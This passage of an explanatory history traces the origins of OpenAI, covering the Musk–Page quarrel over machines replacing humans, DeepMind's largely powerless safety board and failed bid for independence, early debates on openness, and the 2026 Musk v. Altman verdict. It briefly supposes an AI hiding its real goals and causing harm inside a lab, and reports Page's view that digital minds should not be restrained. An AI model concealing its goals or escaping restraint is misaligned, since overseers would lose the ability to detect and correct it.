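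Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in March 2015 and made its grant to the Future of Life Institute that summer. Lempel and Amodei, who was advising him, read the first-round applications. Amodei argued for 11 proposals that the reviewers might otherwise have dropped. Ten of these advanced to the second round, and four won funding.

Karnofsky still had doubts about MIRI after his doubts about the problem had faded. He entered the field through a programme aimed at mainstream academics. When Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI directly, in 2016, it published strong reservations about the research. That year it also gave about $5.6 million to help Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, more than 16 times his 2015 grant. It named two other recipients of the 2015 grants, Selman and Wellman, among the collaborators. The founders' early money probably did the most good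 by helping a much richer funder find people to support.

### The institutions in 2026

CSER is still at Cambridge, where it has been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023. The Future of Humanity Institute, which won the largest of the 2015 grants, closed in April 2024 after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

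The Future of Life Institute has changed the most. It now has more than 35 full-time staff, according to the profile printed beneath Galef (2015), *AI Conference*. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper, far more than Musk gave. It also asks for more now. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed, over ten times as many as signed the 2015 letter. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both. Musk, Hassabis and LeCun signed the 2015 letter but had not signed the new statement when it launched.

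## Why did Musk and Page fall out, and why did DeepMind's safety board fail?

In March 2014, Larry Page told Charlie Rose at a TED conference that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. "He wants to go to Mars, to back up humanity," Page said, and called this a worthy goal, according to Fortune. Their friendship ended within two years. By then they had argued at one of Musk's birthday parties about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. They had also attended the only meeting of the safety board that Google promised when it bought DeepMind.

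Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. Page told Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance that Musk was "kind of homeless" and would email to ask if he could come over that night. Musk used these visits to talk about the dangers of AI. By the time Vance's book came out in May 2015, Musk feared that Page might be naively working on "the end of mankind and some evil AI".

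Page made his remark to Rose two months after Google bought DeepMind, a sale Musk had tried to prevent. Page either didn't know how hard Musk had fought the sale or didn't hold it against him.

### The birthday party

Metz and colleagues place the argument at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, at a resort in California's wine country. After dinner on the first night, Musk and Page debated whether AI would elevate humanity or destroy it, while some of the thirty-odd guests listened. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk later called this "the last straw", though the guests seem to have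 treated it as one more strange Silicon Valley debate.

Isaacson places the same quarrel at a birthday party in Napa Valley, but in 2013, two years earlier. Musk argues that without safeguards AI might make people irrelevant or extinct, and Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people, even in consciousness. Musk answers that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thinks this is sentimental nonsense and makes his accusation. Musk replies, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

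Max Tegmark heard the argument and described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He recalls Page making a "passionate" case for digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Page also told the guests that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. The essay dates the conversation to 2017, but that is probably only the book's publication date. By 2017, Musk and Page were no longer on speaking terms.

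If the quarrel happened in 2013, Page's indifference to extinction helps explain why Musk tried to stop him from buying DeepMind a few months later, and Isaacson tells it that way. If it happened in 2015, Musk had already lost DeepMind to Page and had a grievance before the quarrel.

The evidence for 2015 is better. Metz and colleagues spoke to two of the party's guests, and Musk himself dated the conversation to 2015 under oath in Musk v. Altman, his lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was probably Isaacson's source too, so the 2013 date may rest on his memory alone. Page's warm words in 2014 also fit a later falling-out. Still, the two men had argued about this for years, and they may well have done so at more than one party.

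Musk told the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists" is that Page called him a specieist. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* reports that he was at his most animated when describing these conversations, and that he recalled thinking "This is nuts". If the party was in July 2015, the remark can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had already emailed Musk in May about starting a lab. Musk had also given a different account in April 2023, when he said on television that OpenAI existed because Page, over many late nights of talk, hadn't seemed to take AI safety seriously enough. The earlier account is more believable. In a lawsuit about whether OpenAI betrayed a public-spirited mission, Musk had good reason to trace that mission to a single shocking remark.

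Musk has also given two reasons for the end of the friendship. Metz and colleagues write that the men stopped speaking soon after the party. But Musk told Isaacson that Page felt betrayed when Musk personally recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI, and "refused to hang out with me anymore". I put more weight on the second account because in it Musk is the one who gave offence.

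All these versions come from Musk, from his guests, or from Tegmark, whose institute had taken $10 million of Musk's money. None includes Page's own account of the night. His remark to Rose is the closest thing to first-hand evidence of his views. In it he called backing up humanity a worthy goal, which a man who didn't care whether humanity survived would hardly have said. Page may have believed that people would survive and digital minds would flourish alongside them, a milder view than the one Musk remembers.

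### Would it matter if machines replaced people?

Taken together, the accounts suggest an argument roughly like this:

1. People matter because they are conscious and intelligent, and it makes no difference what they are made of.
2. Machines could one day be conscious too, and more intelligent than people.
3. So a future that belonged to such machines would be at least as good as a human one.
4. So it is wrong to hold digital minds back in order to protect our own species.

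Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who attended the Puerto Rico conference, has expressed views similar to Page's. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession".

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in the debate about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that equal pain is equally bad whichever species feels it. Page applied the idea to machines. That seems fair up to a point. If a machine could suffer, it would be hard to explain why its suffering counted for less just because it ran on silicon.

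It is also a reply to the first thing Musk said. If human consciousness is precious because it is a flicker of light in a dark universe, then a conscious machine is another light, and Musk's reason for protecting people is also a reason to welcome the machine. He needed a different argument, and he could have used at least three.

**Nobody knows whether the machines would be conscious.** Page's step 2 is only that they could be, but step 3 holds only if they are. A system might design rockets and win every argument without feeling anything. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and called it a Disneyland without children. Competition between many kinds of intelligence wouldn't ensure that the winner was conscious either. Just as evolution has produced many successful parasites, competition for resources would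 favour whichever intelligence is best at getting them, and the paperclip maker would be very good at that.

Someone who shares all of Page's values should still want to restrain digital minds for now, even if the machines' future might be good enough to justify a gamble. Suppose the human future is worth 1, the machines' future is worth 10 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't, and the chance that they are conscious is 20%. Handing over the world immediately is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is better than keeping it. But waiting until somebody works out how to tell, and handing over only if the machines are conscious, is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Waiting loses very little, because by Bostrom's arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* even a delay of thousands of years is a tiny part of a very long future. This argument assumes that people can find out whether the machines are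 conscious, and that they will still be in charge when they do.

**People can object to being replaced without being speciesist.** Musk was worried about human extinction. About seven billion people were alive in 2015, and an impartial observer would count every one of their deaths. Similarly, it would be wrong to kill a family of four so that a happier family of six could have their house, and thinking so doesn't show a bias towards the smaller family.

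The accusation is stronger if the change is peaceful. Page expected people to merge with machines. If everyone chose to do so over several generations, nobody would die early, and anyone who still thought the result was terrible would seem to be attached to the human body for its own sake. But Page also expected competition for resources. If people who merged could outwork and outbid everyone else, the rest would have little real choice about merging, just as handloom weavers had little choice about factories.

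**Favouring humanity may need less defence than Page assumed.** Parents favour their own children without believing their children are objectively better than other people's. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us, and thought a person who heard their case could reasonably ask, "Which side are you on?" Musk's reply that he likes humanity is a cruder form of the same idea.

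Singer's side has a strong reply, since people have said much the same about their own race. I think the answer depends on what the loyalty is used to justify. A mother may spend her savings on her own child, but she may not steal another child's dinner. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify declining to build digital minds, because a mind that never exists can't be deprived of anything. A total utilitarian would disagree, because they count failing to create a happy life as a loss. Loyalty to humanity would be a much worse excuse for mistreating digital minds that already existed and could suffer. So Page's complaint gets stronger once such minds have been built, which is a reason to be careful about building them.

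Page was therefore probably right that a conscious machine would matter for its own sake, and wrong that this is a reason to leave AI uncontrolled. Musk's conclusion was better, though he doesn't seem to have had the best arguments for it.

### One meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's safety board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after Google bought the company. It met in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX, according to three people who described the meeting to Metz and colleagues. Page brought Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Hassabis and Suleyman came from DeepMind. The outsiders included Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, the philosopher who later wrote *The Precipice*.

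If the party was in July, Musk and Page had quarrelled only about a month earlier.

DeepMind's founders reported that they were pushing ahead but knew the technology carried serious risks. Then Suleyman gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could cause a surge of disinformation, and that it would replace countless jobs and lead the public to accuse Google of stealing their livelihoods. He said Google would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work, by providing a universal basic income.

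Musk agreed with him. Schmidt said the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it took away.

Page's answer is a little odd, since he had just predicted that the best intelligence would win. If machines become better than people at everything, it's hard to see which jobs they will create for people. His two claims are consistent if he meant that employment would hold up for a few decades and machines would take over later. But then the two sides were talking about different periods, and nobody seems to have pointed this out.

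Suleyman's proposal was also far too big for one company. Paying $1,000 a month to just one million people would cost $12 billion a year, about three quarters of the roughly $16 billion profit Google's parent company made in 2015. Only governments could fund a real basic income. So it isn't surprising that Google's executives turned the proposal down, and their refusal doesn't show much about how they would have handled a dangerous AI system.

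That was the subject the board was created to handle, but the board had nothing to decide yet, because the agreement Hodson reported covered only AGI. In August 2015 DeepMind had a program that played Atari games and another, still secret, that was learning Go. The board apparently had no say over either. It could listen to presentations, but it would gain power only once somebody declared that AGI had arrived, and Google would have had good reason to dispute that.

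The board's membership made things worse, because three members ran the company it was supposed to restrain. Musk, another member, had tried to buy DeepMind himself and was furious that he had failed. Isaacson writes that Musk decided the board was basically bullshit. Within months, he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a competitor.

Hassabis thought AI would be safest if the best researchers all worked on one team, and sometimes talked of gathering elite scientists in a secluded centre to build superintelligence together, according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. Inviting powerful people onto the board was a natural way to keep them inside the project. But board members had to see DeepMind's plans to oversee them, and in 2015 most of the people who were rich, well informed and worried about AI could also start a rival. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was unlikely to found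 a competing lab, but he also had the least power over Google.

The board never met again, not even the following spring, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. That year Hassabis still said that DeepMind had an internal ethics board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, whose names would probably come out "shortly". He also hoped to set up an outside board that several companies could share. Three years later Hodson wrote that the names were still secret.

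It's unclear whether this was the same board. The 2014 agreement may have stayed in force while the people named in it stopped meeting, or DeepMind may have quietly set up a different board. Either way, outsiders could not find out who was on the board or whether it did anything.

### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders then tried to replace the board with something stronger. Mallaby's biography gives the fullest account of this effort, code-named Project Mario. The founders wanted to turn DeepMind into a largely independent organisation with nine directors: three from DeepMind, three from Google's side and three from outside both.

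This was a much better design than the board that met at SpaceX. Five votes make a majority of nine, so neither DeepMind nor Google could outvote the other without at least two of the outsiders. The directors would also have governed DeepMind from day to day, without waiting for AGI. The weak point is how the outsiders would be chosen. If Google could veto candidates, it could hold out for people who usually agreed with it, and if DeepMind's founders picked them, the board would mostly protect the founders.

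The founders also considered a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Under a nonprofit structure, nobody could have demanded a return from DeepMind's research, which presumably appealed to the founders but not to Google.

DeepMind's request for independence was less persuasive because it couldn't afford to leave Alphabet, Google's parent company. It lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone. Most of its revenue came from Alphabet, which paid it £54 million for services such as cooling data centres more efficiently.

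Hoffman, who had already helped fund DeepMind's rival OpenAI, pledged $1 billion to support an independent DeepMind. The pledge was worth about £780 million at 2017 exchange rates, which would have covered DeepMind's losses at their 2017 level for less than three years, or a little over two if Alphabet stopped buying its services. That would have been enough to start again but nowhere near enough to reach AGI, and DeepMind would also have had to find computers to replace Google's.

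The founders also couldn't take the company with them, because Google owned all of it. They could only threaten to leave and take their researchers. When they tried to break away in 2017, Google responded by raising pay and stock awards for them and their staff, Metz and colleagues report, and they stayed. Hodson adds that Alphabet seems to have made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale.

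I don't think this shows that the founders were insincere, because they kept asking for independence for years after they got the raise. It does show how weak their position had become. They no longer had a rival bidder, and every improvement in DeepMind's research made Google less willing to let it go.

They had to convince Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, when Page moved up to run Alphabet. Pichai refused to give DeepMind the independence it wanted. The LessWrong reviewer describes considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017, and says Pichai seems a bit short-sighted about AI in the biography. Page and Brin understood AI's potential better but weren't active enough in the company to overrule him.

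That may be a little unfair to Pichai. The plan would have left Google paying hundreds of millions of pounds a year for a laboratory in which it held a third of the votes. An executive who thought AI was a minor technology might have agreed in order to save money later, but agreeing would have been reckless for one who thought AI was the company's future.

A Google reorganisation had already ended outside oversight of one part of DeepMind. In 2016 Suleyman set up a health division at DeepMind and an independent panel of prominent figures in British health care and technology to scrutinise its work. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and took over Suleyman's main team, and the panel closed. Its members had been free to criticise DeepMind but could not stop Google from reorganising it.

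Page stepped down from Alphabet in December 2019 and Pichai took over there as well. Hodson had described Page as DeepMind's sympathiser at the highest level, so this removed the founders' best hope of going over Pichai's head. (The man who saw nothing wrong with digital minds replacing people had also been the main protector of a company whose founders wanted outside control of them.)

Google ended the talks in April 2021 after years of negotiation, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. The founders had asked for an independent board in 2014 because they didn't want Google to judge its own use of AGI, but the new arrangement let Google do roughly that.

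In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Pichai said that combining them would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). He put Hassabis, who had spent years trying to loosen Google's hold on DeepMind, in charge of the new group.

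## How did these disputes lead to OpenAI?

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". They announced OpenAI less than seven months later.

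*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, which became public through the Musk v. Altman lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. They are much better evidence than the recollections that make up most of this history, because the founders wrote them at the time. But Altman was pitching to Musk, a rich man who had lost DeepMind to Google the year before, so he had a reason to present Google as the problem.

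### Warning the president

Musk says he also took his concerns to the government. He testified in 2026 that he met President Obama in 2015 and "really just wanted to warn him about AI", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Isaacson dates the meeting to May 2015 and reports that Musk thought Obama understood the danger but wouldn't act on it. Isaacson was relying on Musk, though, so Savitt's question is fair. Still, Musk had publicly called for regulatory oversight of AI the previous October, so it would be odd if he had met the president alone and not mentioned the subject.

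Altman and Musk were also planning a public letter asking for regulation. On 24 June, Altman suggested delaying it until the lab was running. He expected more people to support it then, and he offered to leave Musk's name off. The delay was tactically sensible, but it meant that people already building AI would be calling for limits on it.

### From the June plan to the launch

Altman described the rest of his plan in the same email. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it was the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. They would earn a salary plus shares in Y Combinator's startups, so that their pay wouldn't depend on what they built. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for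 the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Gates, Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

That summer Altman and Musk met possible recruits over dinner at the Rosewood, a hotel in Menlo Park. The guests included Sutskever, who was then at Google, and Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Brockman has recalled that they discussed whether it was too late to start a lab with many of the best researchers, and that nobody could show it was impossible. Isaacson describes a small dinner in neighbouring Palo Alto, which may be the same one. In his version, the diners decided that a large number of independent AI systems would be safer than a few owned by big companies.

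By 20 November the plan was for a nonprofit with Altman, Musk and Sutskever as directors, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. This rule was broader than Google's promise to DeepMind, because it applied to any dangerous technology and not only to AGI. But it covered only release. A system that hid its real goals, as Bostrom feared, could do harm inside the lab before anybody asked to release it. The three insiders would also outnumber the two outsiders they chose.

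Musk disliked the structure for other reasons. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, thought the startup shares would muddle the researchers' incentives, and suggested in an email that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) cites this email as evidence that he questioned the nonprofit from the start. He did question it, but only briefly. On 8 December he drafted an opening for the announcement that described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

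Neither Musk's draft of the announcement nor Altman's revision mentions safety, risk or any danger from AI itself. The only threat either one describes is that a few people might control the technology. The omission is weak evidence of what the two men believed. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and many of the researchers they wanted thought his warnings were silly.

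Recruiting was a struggle until the day OpenAI was announced. On the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone in the group the next day, and that its people had been cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word. The group announced OpenAI that afternoon. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

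Some of the founding researchers were giving up a lot of money to work at OpenAI. In an email the following February, Brockman wrote that Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. But DeepMind had offered another, John Schulman, $250,000, which was less than OpenAI paid after the raise.

### The argument for another lab

The founders' reasoning went roughly like this:

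1. Somebody will build AGI, and nobody can prevent it.
2. Unless someone intervenes, Google will probably build it first.
3. It would be dangerous for one company to control AGI.
4. A nonprofit would be a safer developer, because no investor could press it to put profit first.
5. If it spreads the technology widely, many AI systems will keep one another in check.
6. So the founders should start a nonprofit lab and try to beat Google.

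Step 1 is probably true if "prevent" means forever. But even a few years' delay might have been very useful to a safety field with a handful of full-time researchers, and Altman doesn't consider a delay in his email. He and Musk were planning to ask for regulation, so they can't have thought that governments were powerless.

Step 2 was reasonable in 2015. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He exaggerated, since Facebook had hired LeCun and Baidu had hired Ng, but Google did have Hinton, DeepMind and, until December, Sutskever. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind didn't build one in that time, but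 that doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong.

Step 4 is only partly right, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to satisfy, but its leaders can feel just as much pressure to win a race. Two months after the launch, Musk told Brockman that they had to hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind". A nonprofit also finds it harder to raise capital. By July 2017, Sutskever thought AGI would need up to $10 billion of hardware, far more than anyone had ever given to AI research.

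The weakest premise is step 5. Brockman stated it carefully in March 2016, when a fact-checker at *Wired* asked about it. He wrote that a large number of AI systems could restrain a single bad actor if they were all about equally capable, and added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Equal capability is a demanding condition. If a system can improve itself quickly, the first to do so will soon surpass the others, which then can't restrain it. If takeoff is slow, thousands of people running copies of one published system would also be running copies of its faults. They would face a common-cause risk, as settlers on Mars would if they used the same software as Earth.

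Even with equal systems and no shared faults, checks and balances work only if defence is about as easy as attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single company controls AGI and has a 5% chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 groups had the technology instead, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of trying, the chance that at least one tries would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The other groups would have to stop roughly 95% of attempts to bring the risk down to 5%. They might manage that against computer viruses, since a software patch can reach everyone quickly. It would be much harder against an engineered pandemic, because the disease would spread during the months it takes to make a vaccine.

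Steps 2 and 5 also conflict. If Google had most of the computers, it was best placed to use anything OpenAI published. In July 2017, OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips that researchers use to train neural networks, and Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000.

Step 6 also has a gap. If OpenAI reached AGI first, it would be the only organisation that had it, at least until it shared the technology, and under the June plan five people would decide what to do with it. The founders would therefore control AGI for a time before reaching their goal of a world in which nobody controlled it.

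### One project or many?

Hassabis wanted nearly the opposite, a single project for all the best scientists. With no rival close behind, they could take as long as they needed to check that the system was safe. Musk seems to have been thinking of this idea in February 2016 when he complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress".

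The two plans protect against different dangers. A single project is better if the main danger is an accident, because competition gives everyone a reason to cut corners, whereas several labs are better if the main danger is that whoever builds AGI will abuse it. In 2014 Musk mostly warned about the first danger, a machine that people can't control. He then funded a remedy that mainly addresses the second. He could consistently fear both, but a nonprofit's AI would be just as dangerous if nobody could control it.

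Hassabis's plan had a serious weakness too, since it needed everyone to join. Facebook and Baidu were already competing for the same researchers, so by 2015 there was little prospect of a single project even without OpenAI, though OpenAI made it less likely still. Hassabis's own project belonged to Google, whose safety board had met once, in August, with nothing to decide, so even someone who trusted him completely could have worried about who would give him orders.

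### How open was OpenAI meant to be?

The first well-known objection came within a week, on 17 December 2015, when the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on his blog *Slate Star Codex*. He imagined a careful scientist, Dr. Good, racing a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Making an AI safe takes extra work, so Dr. Good needs a head start. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can copy the research, skip the safety work and finish first.

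Alexander's objection assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, which nearly everyone in this debate accepted. It also assumes a fast, or "hard", takeoff. If takeoff is slow, openness looks much better, since more people can find faults and no single group gets far ahead.

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is blacked out in the released emails sent Musk a link to the post. The sender congratulated him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then said that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

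Sutskever largely conceded the point. He wrote that if takeoff was hard and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person who had an "overwhelming amount of hardware". As they got closer to building AI, it would make sense "to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

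This is a better policy than publishing everything forever, but it requires the lab to know when to stop. Alexander worried about a takeoff that gives little warning, in which case the lab might publish the crucial idea before anyone recognised its importance. Sutskever also thought sharing everything was right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", a reason unrelated to safety.

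The founders didn't keep the policy entirely secret. Brockman told *Wired*'s fact-checker that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording. Brockman left out the part about recruitment. Anyone who took the name OpenAI literally would still have expected more openness than the founders had in mind.

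### The billion dollars

OpenAI said at its launch that backers including Musk, Altman, Hoffman and Thiel had committed $1 billion. The founders had first thought of announcing $100 million. On 22 November Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and proposed $1 billion. He wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

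*Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. That is less than 4% of the $1 billion announced. His lawyers later said he had contributed about $44 million through 2020. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Together, these donations come to at least roughly 13% of the announced amount.

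The shortfall is a little less serious than it looks, because the founders said in the launch announcement that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. Nobody had promised to hand it over by 2017, but there was no sign that it would arrive later either. Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter, and at that rate $1 billion would have taken him fifty years. According to Savitt, he stopped these payments during the 2017 argument over who would control OpenAI.

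A gift of $38 million would have been enormous for AI safety, nearly four times what Musk had pledged to the Future of Life Institute and more than twenty times what the whole field had spent in 2014. But it was a small budget for overtaking Google, which had paid more than that for Hinton and two students. The money got OpenAI started, but OpenAI could not rely on gifts of that size if Sutskever was right about the cost of hardware.

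### Fear or rivalry?

Musk and OpenAI gave the jury different accounts of why he had funded the lab. Musk traced OpenAI's origin to Page calling him a "specieist". He said that he had talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", and that his brother called it "a buzzkill". He argued that the people building AGI should not need to make money from it, though he later acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, is a for-profit. Savitt, for OpenAI, told the jurors that Musk cared most about beating Google, and that he sued because he "didn't get his way with OpenAI". According to Axios, the cross-examination implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge.

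Musk's fear of AI came before the plan for OpenAI. He was warning about AI in June 2014, a year before Altman's email, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research without getting a company in return. He also expressed his fear of DeepMind in private emails, where the only people he could impress were colleagues who already agreed with him. He agreed to Altman's whole plan in June 2015, probably before the quarrel with Page.

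Musk's rivalry with Google is just as evident. On launch day he told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but had right on their side. He had tried to buy DeepMind and failed, and he was now hiring away one of Google's best researchers. But this evidence can't separate rivalry from concern about safety, because anyone who sincerely thought Google would misuse AGI would also want to beat Google.

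In 2017, the founders had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise money and were negotiating over who would run it. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but it published a message from that September in which Zilis, acting as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. Musk testified that he had sought a majority of the shares and four of the seven board seats, but that new shareholders would have diluted his stake over time, as they had at Tesla. OpenAI responds that nobody had any assurance he would give up his majority on the board.

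On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", said they shared that fear, and wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if ...". They were applying OpenAI's founding argument to one of its founders, and their objection is a good one. If it's dangerous for one person to control AGI, it's still dangerous when that person means well, and Musk had never suggested in 2015 that Hassabis meant badly. Musk replied the same day that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. He left the board the following February.

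Musk may have believed that he was the safest person to control AGI, in which case his fear and his wish for control were the same motive. But in 2015 he accepted a nonprofit in which he would own nothing, and someone who only wanted to win would probably not have done that. Fear of AI in Google's hands is therefore the best explanation of why he helped start OpenAI, though it explains much less about why he left.

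There is less evidence about Altman's motives. In February 2015, before he had a lab to promote, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and his June plan gave him no ownership of the technology. But he gave himself a seat on every version of the board. In the same 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman, who had worked with him for almost two years, asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals and why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

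### What the jury decided

The trial did not settle whether anyone broke the founding promises. Musk claimed he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers said his donations were unconditional. In an earlier ruling, quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it "a toss-up" whether he had created a charitable trust.

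The emails are awkward for Musk on the first condition because his "Yup" shows that within a month of the launch he accepted that OpenAI would one day stop sharing its science. He could reply that he had agreed to secrecy for the sake of safety, not to protect a product. On the second condition, his November 2015 preference for an ordinary company makes it harder to argue that he would only ever have given to a nonprofit, though it doesn't cancel what he and the others later announced.

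On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so they did not decide the merits of his claims. According to Tom's Hardware, California allows three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so the jurors had to decide whether he had known enough to sue before roughly August 2021 on the first claim and August 2022 on the second. He testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances and concluded that the charity had been "stolen" only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers said he had known about the plan for a for-profit since 2017 and had registered a company for that purpose.

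The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims. She had ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, which limited what Stuart Russell, one of Musk's witnesses, could discuss. So the court didn't rule on whether OpenAI had kept its promises, and it wasn't asked whether starting OpenAI had been a good way to make AI safer.

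Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026), his lawyers were preparing in late May for both the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. The appeal may be difficult because, as Gonzalez Rogers pointed out, the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on the facts. Even if he won, the case would most likely return to Oakland, where a judge or jury would still have to decide what the founders had promised in 2015.

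## How have the founders ranked AI and spaceflight since 2015?

On 3 June 2026, SpaceX filed an updated prospectus for its initial public offering. The prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), puts the company's potential market at $28.5 trillion, of which AI accounts for 93% and space for a little over 1%. But Musk earns the largest award in his pay package, a billion shares worth $135 billion at the planned offering price, only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and a permanent colony of at least a million people is living on Mars.

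Musk has often talked about AI and spaceflight since 2015, and his companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on both. His statements and that spending suggest different rankings.

### Rockets and xAI in 2023

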